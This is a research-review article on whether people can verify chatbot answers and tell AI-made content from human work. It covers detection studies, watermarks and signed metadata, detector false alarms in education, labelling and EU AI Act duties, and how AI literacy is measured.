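Surveys give higher figures, though they rely on self-reports. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users in a UK study said they clicked through to links. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 4% of people in 27 countries and territories said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, but only 9% use chatbots for news, so more than four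 in ten of those users say they always or often click through.

Among people who clicked links, chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they did so to verify the news or learn more about its source. But people who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in it, so they may check more than people who use chatbots for schoolwork or office work.

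### Subject knowledge

Knowing a subject can lead people to doubt an answer, suggest where to look, and help them understand a source well enough to see that it doesn't support the claim. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 researchers, two of whom decided to check because they thought the chatbot had attributed a claim to the wrong source.

Some people also skipped the check because they recognised part of the answer, though this doesn't show that the rest is right. One researcher accepted a suggestion about intersectionality (the study of how forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism combine) because they already knew the concept and its originator, and planned to consult a library later.

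People weren't consistently careful with unfamiliar material. The researchers often accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read, even though they were least able to spot mistakes in those. One participant looked for sources after realising how little they knew about a topic, but later accepted another new idea as useful because they had never heard of it.

### What students look at

Students judge AI output on much more than whether it is true. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, studied 44 students at two US universities who used a chatbot for a course project. After receiving a suggestion, they had to choose "accept" or "adapt" and explain why. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight criteria.

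| Criterion | What students asked |
|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Is it factually right? |
| **Completeness** | Does it have enough detail and examples? |
| **Relevance** | Does it fit the assignment? |
| **Personalisation** | Does it suit my audience? |
| **Practicality** | Would it work in practice? |
| **Creativity** | Is it original, or too generic? |
| **Bias and fairness** | Is it neutral and inclusive? |
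| **Ethics and responsibility** | Would it be right to use this? |

The mix partly reflects the assignments, since most of the students were designing lessons or training courses, where a workable and original idea may matter more than factual accuracy. The tool also required them to give reasons, so the list doesn't show what they would have considered on their own.

None of the eight criteria covers where a claim came from. Even the comments about accuracy didn't always involve checking. One student wrote that the chatbot "explained the concept well", which could also describe a clear but wrong explanation.

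Students who adapted the chatbot's suggestions scored only slightly higher than those who accepted them (1.61 against 1.44) on a measure of how well they evaluated information. The difference could easily be chance, although with 44 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a teacher can't assume that a student who has edited an AI's text has also checked it.

When asked specifically about trusting a source, students do mention where it comes from. *Information competence and critical thinking in digital environments* (2026) reports a survey of 77 trainee teachers in Kazakhstan, in which 49 named clear author credentials as a reason to trust a source and 25 named transparent methods or data. A chatbot's answer has no author with credentials and no research methods, so students who want to apply these standards have to open the sources behind it.

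## Can people tell whether AI made a text, image or recording?

Most people can't reliably tell whether AI made something, though their accuracy depends heavily on what they are judging. Provenance here means the origin of an item, which is separate from the source of a claim.

An item can also have a mixed origin. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's ideas from its prose, either of which can come from a person or an AI. For example, a student may have a chatbot polish their own argument, or may put a chatbot's argument into their own words. Most experiments leave out such cases and have participants judge only whether a person or an AI made the item.

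### Judging without help

Across 56 studies with 86,155 participants, people correctly judged whether content was AI-generated 55.5% of the time, according to a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues cited in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Many of today's AI generators are newer than those studies.

Recent experiments cover text, images, voices and video. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) used fragments of news. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how adults judged real portraits and AI versions of the same people. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used pictures chosen to be difficult. Müller and Choong ran an online listening game. The video experiments were *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which showed silent clips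 of everyday scenes; *Synthetic Realities* (2026), which compared three ways of generating clips; and *FakeParts* (2025), which included real clips that AI had partly altered. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time in each experiment for which a percentage is given below.

| Experiment | Participants | AI systems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News text:** *Can Humans Tell?* | 1,054 | GPT-4o and smaller open models | Ratings of AI and human text almost identical |
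| **Portraits:** Kim and colleagues | 1,667 | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 85% |
| **Difficult images:** Pavão | 165 | Midjourney | 54% |
| **Voices:** Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 speech systems | 69% |
| **Everyday video:** Xue and colleagues | 973 | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62% |
| **Film, history and environment video:** *Synthetic Realities* | 87 | Three generation techniques | About 60% |
| **Partly altered and fully generated video:** *FakeParts* | 80 | Several, including Veo 2 | 75% |

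The gap between 85% and 54% for images shows how much results depend on which images a study uses. Pavão kept only pictures that were hard to classify, while Kim and colleagues had the generators recreate a set of photographs. Neither figure measures how often people recognise AI images in general.

The participants couldn't distinguish AI-written news text from human-written news text at all, and text from a small model that anyone can download was as hard to identify as text from GPT-4o. Each person judged only about two fragments on average, so the results apply to readers as a group, and the experiment could easily have missed a few people who were good at telling the difference.

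The most deceptive videos seem to be those generated entirely from a written description. In *Synthetic Realities*, Xue and colleagues cite an accuracy of 43% for such clips, so people took most of them for real footage. In *FakeParts*, people easily spotted videos with an obviously changed style but had trouble when AI had filled in or extended part of the frame.

People also mistake real recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong's participants recognised 71.2% of the fake voices but only 64.1% of the real ones, so they called more than a third of the real recordings fake. In a similar game in 2021, 472 people recognised about 73% of each. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That is plausible, but the two games didn't use all the same real recordings, and at least one of the collections used in 2026 was newer than the first game. Some of the drop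 may come from recordings that are harder to judge.

Although the overall figure for fakes was stable, it differed between the systems that made them. People recognised about three quarters of the fakes from older types of speech system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which an ordinary fraudster could most easily use.

People on a phone call usually want to know whether the caller is who they claim to be, which is a different question from whether the voice is AI-generated. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people judged a cloned voice to belong to the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time.

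People may be less or more accurate in everyday life than in these experiments. Participants knew that some items were fake and looked for signs of it, which someone scrolling through videos may never do. But people outside an experiment can check who posted a video, search for other footage of the event or ask someone else.

### Why familiar clues mislead

A clue is useful only if it is more common in AI-made items than in human-made ones. If 60% of AI articles and 60% of newspaper articles have a neutral tone, readers can't use that tone to tell them apart, even if it seems machine-like.

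Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to explain their judgements of 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated. Those with little experience of AI writing took any fancy or rare word as a sign of AI. They also attributed neutral writing to AI. They thought correct grammar suggested a human author, although the human authors made more grammatical errors than the AI.

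The more successful readers knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Some observed that AI often writes "notes" or "explains" where human journalists keep writing "says".

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Czech speakers wrongly expected AI texts to have a rigid style and also made wrong assumptions about readability. Müller and Choong cite research in which preconceptions about accents and background noise misled listeners. Kim and colleagues mention AI-generated faces that people judged to be human more often than they did real ones.

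Some clues that used to identify AI-generated content no longer work. Early synthetic voices sounded robotic, and early AI images often had deformed hands. Developers work to remove such flaws, so a person who still relies on them will mistake the newest fakes for genuine content.

### Who does better

People who regularly write with AI can be very good at recognising its text. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, and the one who used AI daily did almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to that reader's, and all four also did well. On the first 60 articles, written by people and GPT-4o, these five experienced readers recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The other four original readers, who didn't use AI for writing, recognised 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7%, which is close to guessing.

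A majority vote of the five experienced readers misjudged only one of the 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or rewritten to evade detection. Individual readers were less reliable. One of the five recognised 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% when OpenAI's newer o1-pro model wrote them, and none when the researchers also used that model to try to make the text sound human.

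The experiment shows that the skill exists, but nine readers are too few to show how common it is among people who use AI for writing. The skill also may not have come from using AI. The successful readers did editing, copywriting and creative writing, so they may already have been unusually attentive to style.

In the portrait experiment, accuracy fell with age, from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. Müller and Choong found no such decline for voices, but they compared only people aged 18 to 49, and much of the drop for portraits came after 49.

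### Can teachers recognise an AI essay?

Teachers do little better than other readers. In an early experiment described in UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, teachers saw pairs of essays, one by a high school student and one by ChatGPT, and picked out the AI essay about 70% of the time, compared with 62% for students. Judging a pair is easier than judging a single essay because the reader knows that exactly one of the two came from an AI.

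The experiments in *Do teachers spot AI?* were closer to ordinary marking. Neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could identify ChatGPT's texts among students' essays, although more experienced teachers showed some signs of judging more accurately. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly attributed an average of 2.7 out of four reflections, compared with the two expected from guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes 63 university lecturers who recognised 57% of AI texts but mistook 36% of human texts for AI.

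Markers who aren't looking for AI rarely report it. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* describes how University of Reading researchers secretly mixed ChatGPT's exam answers in with real students' work. The markers almost never flagged the ChatGPT answers and graded them as highly as the students' or higher. Some markers may have suspected AI but not reported it because they couldn't prove it.

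These teachers and markers judged work by students they didn't know, as No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?* points out about its own test. A teacher who has read a pupil's classwork for a year might well notice a sudden change in style, but that wouldn't prove that AI wrote the essay, since a parent or tutor could have helped.

### Does training help?

Short training can help, at least straight afterwards. In *Generative AI Literacy Training* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson and judged another 40. The lesson covered signs such as impossible anatomy, unreadable lettering, and shadows that don't fit the light. Accuracy rose nine percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval about 3 to 15 points).

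Most of the improvement was on real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points. This is encouraging because earlier lessons had often made people suspicious of everything. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by five. They also mention that a written checklist without example images made no significant difference.

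All of the analysts received the lesson, so part of their gain may have come from practice with the first 40 images. The researchers also tested them right after the lesson, using images from systems available in 2024 or earlier, so the experiment can't show whether the analysts would still do better a month later or with images from a 2026 generator.

Feedback also seems to help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who learned immediately whether they were right improved significantly and became better at judging when to be confident. Müller and Choong's listeners also received feedback after every clip. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% after the fifteenth, and stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Some of that rise may reflect weaker players giving up earlier.

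Little research has tested whether trained people keep their advantage as generators change. Four of the five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study coped well with a newer model, but the fifth's performance collapsed, so the advantage may not last for everyone. People who learn today's telltale signs will probably need retraining with new examples as those signs disappear.

### Signed metadata

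Technical aids don't depend on a person noticing anything odd. One approach is to attach a signed record of an item's history. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. For an image, it works roughly as follows.

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made or changed the image.
2. The software calculates a "hash", a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data, and adds it to the record.
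3. It signs the record with a secret digital key belonging to the company or person responsible. A certificate links that key to their name.
4. Later, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both are valid, the viewer can see who signed the record, which tool produced the image and which edits the record lists. If someone has changed the image without updating the record, the check fails.

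The metadata that records an image's origin is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and some websites remove it when people upload files. An AI image that has lost this metadata looks like any other image without it.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a picture shows what it seems to show. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph an AI image on a screen, and the camera would correctly sign the result as a photograph it had taken.

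### Watermarks

A watermark puts the signal into the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to see, and users can upload the image to a matching detector to check for the watermark. Because the pattern runs through the whole picture, it can survive a screenshot or moderate cropping, which would remove signed metadata.

A text watermark influences which words the model chooses. In a simple version, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half a different way for each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. SynthID relies on the same idea but scores words in a more elaborate way.

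Suppose 70% of the words in watermarked text come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A 200-word watermarked text would contain about 140 favoured words. An ordinary one would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of seven, so the detector would hardly ever confuse them. With only 20 words, the expected numbers would be 14 and 10, and about 6% of ordinary texts would contain 14 or more by chance.

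Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts and in answers that leave little choice of words, such as a list of dates. Translating a text or having another model rewrite it can erase the watermark, and heavy editing can erase one from an image. A detector finds only the watermarks it was built to find, so if SynthID's detector finds nothing, the item may still come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID.

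### Statistical detectors

A statistical detector works without cooperation from the company that made the AI. Its developers usually train it on many texts known to be written by either people or AI, and it learns which patterns of wording distinguish the two. The user pastes in a text and receives a verdict or a score, such as "85% AI".

An AI detector's score is easy to misread. Depending on the product, it may estimate how much of the text an AI wrote or how likely it is that an AI was involved at all. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* warns that a single percentage can change how a teacher reads a paper. A teacher who accepts a detector's wrong verdict without checking it has overrelied on AI.

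The best detectors have become very accurate on text that is entirely human or entirely AI-generated. Desai and colleagues tested them on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general AI model given a simple instruction, each recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-generated and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the results don't especially favour Pangram over the general models.

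Other tools are much less reliable. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) tested six on 49 human-written samples, and their scores ranged from 55% to 100%. Short texts are especially hard to classify because they contain few patterns, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026). It also cites a small 2023 study in which many detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones. People can also disguise AI text. In Russell and colleagues' tests, the detector GPTZero recognised every ordinary GPT-4o article but only 47% of o1-pro articles rewritten to sound human.

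Text that mixes human and AI work remains difficult to identify. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised at least 96% of the fully AI-generated texts but only 81% of those in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of the latter had received very light edits, so a detector could reasonably classify them as human. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test on 81 essays of Turnitin, a detector that many universities use. The results suggested that such tools may overstate minor use of AI and understate heavier use.

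For images, general AI models now beat most people on some tests but can be badly biased. On Kim and colleagues' portraits, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI portraits but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as AI. Across 19 models, changing the example pictures shown beforehand and repeating the test altered the answer at least once for about a quarter of the images. Kamali and colleagues note that specialised image detectors can fail on cropped, compressed or resized pictures. Social media sites routinely make these changes to uploads.

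### How a good detector accuses honest students

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false accusations when honest essays greatly outnumber AI-written ones. If a university checks 10,000 essays and almost all are honest, a detector that recognises 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would wrongly flag almost 100.

| AI-written essays | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
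|---|---|---|---|
| **2,000** | 1,900 | 80 | 4% |
| **500** | 475 | 95 | 17% |
| **100** | 95 | 99 | 51% |

The detector is the same in every row. When 100 essays are AI-written, half of the accused students are innocent, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of the essays that students wrote themselves. A 1% false alarm rate therefore doesn't mean a teacher can be 99% certain that an accused student cheated.

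The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay. A student who hands in 40 honest essays during a degree has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^40), if the detector's errors are independent. They may not be, since a detector could repeatedly flag a student with an unusual style and never flag most others.

Desai and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.01% for the best systems. At that rate, the number of honest essays wrongly flagged in the middle row would fall from 95 to about one. However, their human texts were all in English, and they had removed ones of doubtful origin. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram considered human. Some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written, but if all were false alarms, the same rate would mean 48 of 9,500 honest essays were wrongly flagged.

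Relying on teachers' own judgement would be far worse. If they did as well as the 63 lecturers, they would catch 285 of the 500 AI essays and wrongly suspect 3,420 that students wrote themselves. A flag from a good detector doesn't prove that a student used AI, but it is a reason to look at their drafts or talk to them about the essay.

### How people read labels

Labelling content as AI-generated affects what people think of it, though not always in a helpful way. Xue and colleagues cite research in which people consistently valued content less when it carried an AI label. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which a warning that AI might have written the texts didn't significantly improve detection but did reduce trust in the content overall. A reader who reacts this way will doubt accurate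 AI text as well as false text.

AI labels may also make unlabelled content seem more credible than it should. Psychologists observed this "implied truth effect" with fact-checkers' warnings. False headlines without a warning seemed more accurate when other headlines had one. Those warnings were about truth rather than AI use, so the research doesn't show how strong the effect is for AI labels. But people who often see AI labels could easily assume that an unlabelled video is real.

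In American campaign advertising in 2026, the lack of a disclaimer did not mean that an advertisement was made without AI. In May, 48% of the 33 AI-made advertisements that researchers had identified had a disclaimer, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By 11 October the researchers had found 220, and fewer than 30% had one (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The true share is probably lower, since the researchers found some of the advertisements by searching for disclaimers. No federal rule required a disclaimer, although many states had laws on AI in political advertising.

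Suppose 100 of 1,000 campaign videos are AI-made and 30 of those are labeled as AI-made. Of the 970 videos without a label, 70 are AI-made. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a video is AI-made only from 10% to about 7%, so it offers little reassurance.

### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment, in force since 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers older systems too.

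A machine-readable mark could be signed metadata or a watermark, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *The deadline your compliance plan is probably missing*. People need suitable software to see it, unlike a visible label. The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling.

Separate rules require people who use the systems professionally to disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The amendment didn't delay these duties, according to ComplianceHub. A student's essay for a teacher isn't published to inform the public, so schools still need their own rules.

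### Origin does not settle truth

Knowing that AI made a video is not enough to tell whether the words in it are invented. Two advertisements about James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, used AI-generated versions of him. In one, the AI-generated Talarico delivered an invented monologue about God and gender. In the other, he read out social media posts that the real Talarico had written, as PolitiFact reports. A perfect detector would label both videos as AI-generated, so viewers would have to look up the posts to learn that the second used his own words.

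Identifying a fake may not tell people what they need to know either. Kamali and colleagues recount that after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it could carry out safety inspections, and 32 services ran late. Because the earthquake was real, Network Rail would have needed an inspection to know whether the bridge was safe, even if a detector had shown that the image was AI-generated.

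## How is the ability to judge AI content measured, and do people know how much of it they have?

Researchers measure the ability to judge AI content either by asking people to rate themselves or by giving them tasks with right and wrong answers. The two methods often rank the same people differently. Both require first deciding what the ability includes, which several international bodies have tried to do.

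### What the frameworks include

DigComp is the European Commission's description of digital competence, and many EU countries use it to plan courses and tests. *DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025), the fifth and latest edition, has 21 competences in five areas, with over 500 "learning outcomes", or statements of what a person should know or be able to do. AI comes up in all five areas and does not have one of its own.

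UNESCO published two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. The student framework has 12 competencies in four groups: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems.

The newest of the three is the AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education. The OECD and European Commission released a draft in May 2025, received comments from over 2,000 people, and launched the final version on 18 June 2026.

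DigComp and the AI Literacy Framework both explicitly cover judging accuracy. One of DigComp's five areas is searching for, evaluating and managing information, and dealing with misinformation was a priority for the new edition. The AI Literacy Framework, from the OECD and the Commission, includes critically evaluating what AI systems produce in its definition of AI literacy, according to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*. UNESCO's student framework is less direct, as none of its 12 competency titles mentions checking an output, although a teacher could cover it under "safe and responsible use".

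Tracing sources gets less attention. DigComp's 2022 edition already included evaluating the credibility and reliability of sources, which applies to AI answers as well as websites. But the AI Literacy Framework's definition and UNESCO's competency titles don't mention sources, so a course could follow either closely without ever having students open a cited page.

All three frameworks cover responsible behaviour. DigComp puts it in the same area as safety, wellbeing and the environmental impact of technology, and UNESCO makes ethics one of its four groups. But the AI Literacy Framework covers ethical questions throughout, including privacy, intellectual property and misinformation, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

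The breadth of these frameworks suits a curriculum but makes measurement harder. A student may know a lot about privacy and the energy use of data centres and still miss a false date. A single AI literacy score that combines all of these won't show whether the student can judge an answer.

### A legal duty without a required level

The EU's AI Act has required AI literacy at work since February 2025. Article 4 originally obliged organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff had enough of it. The Commission later proposed removing this direct duty, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal in March 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

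The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, set a weaker duty. Organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The reasons given in the preamble are that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden small companies in particular.

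Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that organisations don't need a standard course, certificate or AI officer. But it recommends that they keep records of what they have done, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

An employer can therefore comply without finding out whether its staff can recognise a wrong answer. The Act's definition of AI literacy refers to using AI systems in an informed way and being aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harms, but it doesn't mention accuracy.

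### What PISA 2029 will test

PISA, the OECD's international study of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. The study as a whole will cover more than 90 countries and economies, according to ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run it. Students will work in simulated online environments with social media and generative AI tools, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*.

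The first draft of the plan, by Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, lists five competences: acting ethically and responsibly, finding and using media, analysing and evaluating it, taking part and collaborating, and creating content. In the example task, the student is asked by chat message to analyse a news story on a simulated website. The student can open a new tab, search by keyword, look through the results and compare several pages before answering.

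These are the steps of lateral reading, so the test could show whether students know how to leave a page and check it. Students will also complete a questionnaire, which should let researchers compare their answers about themselves with what they do in the tasks. But students who know they are taking a test may check much more carefully than they do at home, so a good result would show ability rather than habit. The OECD may still change the design, and a test this prominent could influence what schools teach before educators have agreed on what AI literacy is.

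### Self-ratings and tests

In a self-report measure, people assess their own ability. For example, in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) asked 382 students at an American university to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed with the statement "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content."

A performance measure scores people on tasks they can get right or wrong. In one test question from *Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* (Liu, Zhang and Pan, 2026), an AI has analysed a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end and free at the other, but wrongly treated it as resting on supports at both ends. With an evenly spread load, that mistake would make the greatest bending force on the beam look a quarter of its true size. Students choose from four options, and only one earns a point.

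Self-ratings are quick to collect, and they measure confidence, which may affect whether people check AI content. Their main weakness is that people can't factor in errors they never noticed. People also compare themselves with different groups, so a computer science student surrounded by experts may rate themselves lower than a less knowledgeable student in another department.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate people's ability to judge AI content. Someone who guesses on every question with four options will get a quarter of them right on average. Choosing the best of four responses is also easier than noticing a problem without a hint that there is one.

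The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) is another performance measure, with 20 multiple-choice questions for university students. In its developers' study, GLAT scores predicted students' performance on tasks with a chatbot better than the students' ratings of their own skill did. This is good evidence for testing people rather than asking them to rate themselves, although doing well with a chatbot's help isn't the same as catching its errors.

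Policymakers often rely on self-reports without making this obvious. According to Cosgrove and Cachia's report on DigComp, 56% of EU adults had at least basic digital skills in 2023, while 43% of secondary students did not. The adult figure comes from a survey of what people say they have done online, but the students took a test on a computer, so the two figures can't show which group is more skilled. The same report states that 42% of workers reported a gap in their AI skills in 2024, a figure that leaves out anyone who has a gap but doesn't know it.

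### A survey and test of 1,206 engineering students

Liu and colleagues used both kinds of measure on the same people. In May and June 2026 they surveyed mechanical engineering students at three universities in eastern China, all of whom had used generative AI. They received 1,378 responses and removed 172 that failed an attention check, leaving 1,206.

The students first rated themselves on 20 statements about choosing AI tools, writing prompts, checking output and using AI responsibly. They then answered 12 scenario questions like the one about the cantilever. Other scenarios involved protecting confidential data, checking units, disclosing the use of AI, and replacing unverifiable citations. The students also reported how often they made eight kinds of check, such as recalculating a result or looking up a source.

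Finally, they wrote answers to two tasks with plausible but flawed AI output. In the first, an AI had used a bending formula to analyse a solid round shaft that was being twisted. It had also left out the units, the safety factor and the stress the material could withstand. In the second, an AI recommended the aluminium alloy 7075-T6 for a welded bracket that would spend years by the sea. It had considered only the alloy's strength, although 7075-T6 is difficult to weld and can crack in salty conditions.

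Each task was worth six points: up to two for identifying the main error, up to two for naming suitable evidence or tools to check it, one for considering risks or constraints, and one for a workable correction. Two raters marked the answers independently, without seeing the students' other results, and agreed closely.

On average, students rated themselves 3.1 out of 5, got 7.4 of the 12 test questions right, and earned 6.1 of the 12 points for the flawed output. The table shows the correlations between the four measures, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

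| | Self-rating | Test score | Reported checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test score** | 0.265 | | |
| **Reported checking** | 0.252 | 0.398 | |
| **Score on flawed AI output** | 0.095 | 0.404 | 0.493 |

The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.265 (95% confidence interval 0.212 to 0.317), which means the two measures share about 7% of their variance. If both measures follow a bell curve, the student with the higher self-rating in a randomly chosen pair will also have the higher test score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

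Some of the weakness comes from imprecise measurement, since no short questionnaire or test captures a skill perfectly. Liu and colleagues report a reliability of 0.885 for the self-ratings and 0.720 for the test. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.265 / √(0.885 × 0.720) ≈ 0.33

Even with perfectly precise measures, the two would share only about 11% of their variance, so students had only a limited idea of how well they would do.

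The bottom row of the table is more relevant to judging AI content. Self-ratings shared less than 1% of their variance with students' scores on the flawed output. A teacher who wanted to know which students could find the errors would have learned almost nothing by asking them how skilled they were. The multiple-choice test would have been considerably more useful, since it shared about 16% of its variance with scores on the flawed output.

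Surprisingly, students' reports of how often they check predicted the scores best, although these were self-reports too. People may find it easier to say how often they recalculate a result than to judge how good they are at evaluating AI. But the marking could also explain the link, because a third of the points were for naming suitable ways to check, and students who check often will know more of them.

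Liu and colleagues also tested whether checking explained part of the link between literacy and performance. In their model, students with higher test scores reported more checking, and those who checked more found more flaws. This indirect link made up about a third of the total relationship. But a model in which performance predicted checking also worked, so the analysis can't show that checking more often makes students better at finding errors. Good engineers may do well on all of these measures.

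The students completed everything online without supervision. The researchers told them not to use AI or other help but could not verify that they complied. If some pasted the questions into a chatbot, their results partly measure the chatbot's ability. This could have weakened the correlation between self-ratings and test scores, since a student with little confidence could still have submitted excellent answers.

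The researchers collected all the data in a single period, so they could not track how students' skills or self-ratings changed. The students also came from one field and three universities, so the results may differ for other groups, such as history students checking a chatbot's references or office workers who have used the same AI tool for years.

### Why a weak correlation isn't the Dunning-Kruger effect

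These results may look like an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect. According to this idea, people with little skill overestimate themselves the most because they need the same skill to do a task and to see that they have done it badly. For example, someone who doesn't know how a cantilever works can't solve a problem about one or tell that their solution is wrong.

Correlation measures whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, so a weak correlation doesn't show that people rate themselves too highly. If every student had rated themselves one point lower, the correlation would still have been 0.265.

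The two results also don't share a common scale, so researchers can't say whether a self-rating of 3.1 out of 5 is higher or lower than a score of 7.4 out of 12. To say that a student overestimated their ability, they need to know which test score each rating should correspond to, and Liu and colleagues' measures don't provide that.

Researchers sometimes try to solve this by standardising both measures, so that each student's result shows how far they are above or below average. This creates a new problem because low scorers then appear to overestimate themselves and high scorers appear too modest. With a correlation of 0.265, we would expect students who scored 1.5 standard deviations below average on the test (about 3 right answers out of 12) to rate themselves only about 0.4 standard deviations below average (1.5 × 0.265). Students who scored 1.5 standard deviations above average would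 likewise rate themselves only about 0.4 above.

This pattern, which people associate with the Dunning-Kruger effect, appears whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated. Statisticians call it regression to the mean. If we start from the self-ratings in the same data, the pattern reverses. Students who rated themselves 1.5 standard deviations below average would be expected to score only 0.4 below average on the test. The students who rated themselves lowest now appear to underestimate their ability, and those who rated themselves highest appear to overestimate it.

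For this reason, Liu and colleagues removed an earlier analysis that sorted students by the difference between their standardised scores. They explicitly decline to call their result a demonstration of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

A better test would ask students how many of the 12 questions they thought they had answered correctly, so that the estimate and the score were in the same units. Researchers would also have to account for luck, because a student who made unlucky guesses would score low and seem overconfident even if their estimate matched their true ability. One solution is to sort students by skill using half the questions and measure their overestimation on the other half. If the weakest students still overestimated their scores the most, bad luck on the first half could not explain it.

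### AI makes people surer of their answers

Comparing confidence with accuracy on the same task avoids some of these problems. Liu and colleagues didn't ask students how confident they were in each answer, but two of the experiments with unreliable AI measured confidence.

In Marcoccia and colleagues' first film experiment with money at stake, the AI was almost always wrong. Without AI, people's average confidence, out of 100, was within five points of the percentage of questions they answered correctly. With AI, average confidence was 66 points too high when no money was at stake and about 56 points too high when people could lose money. A confidence rating isn't quite the same as an estimated chance of being right, but the groups without AI used the same scale, so that difference can hardly explain such a large gap.

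The difference was smaller in Shaw and Nave's first experiment with puzzles. People who worked alone were already about 20 points too confident, and people with the chatbot were about 26 points too confident, assuming the chatbot was right and wrong equally often.

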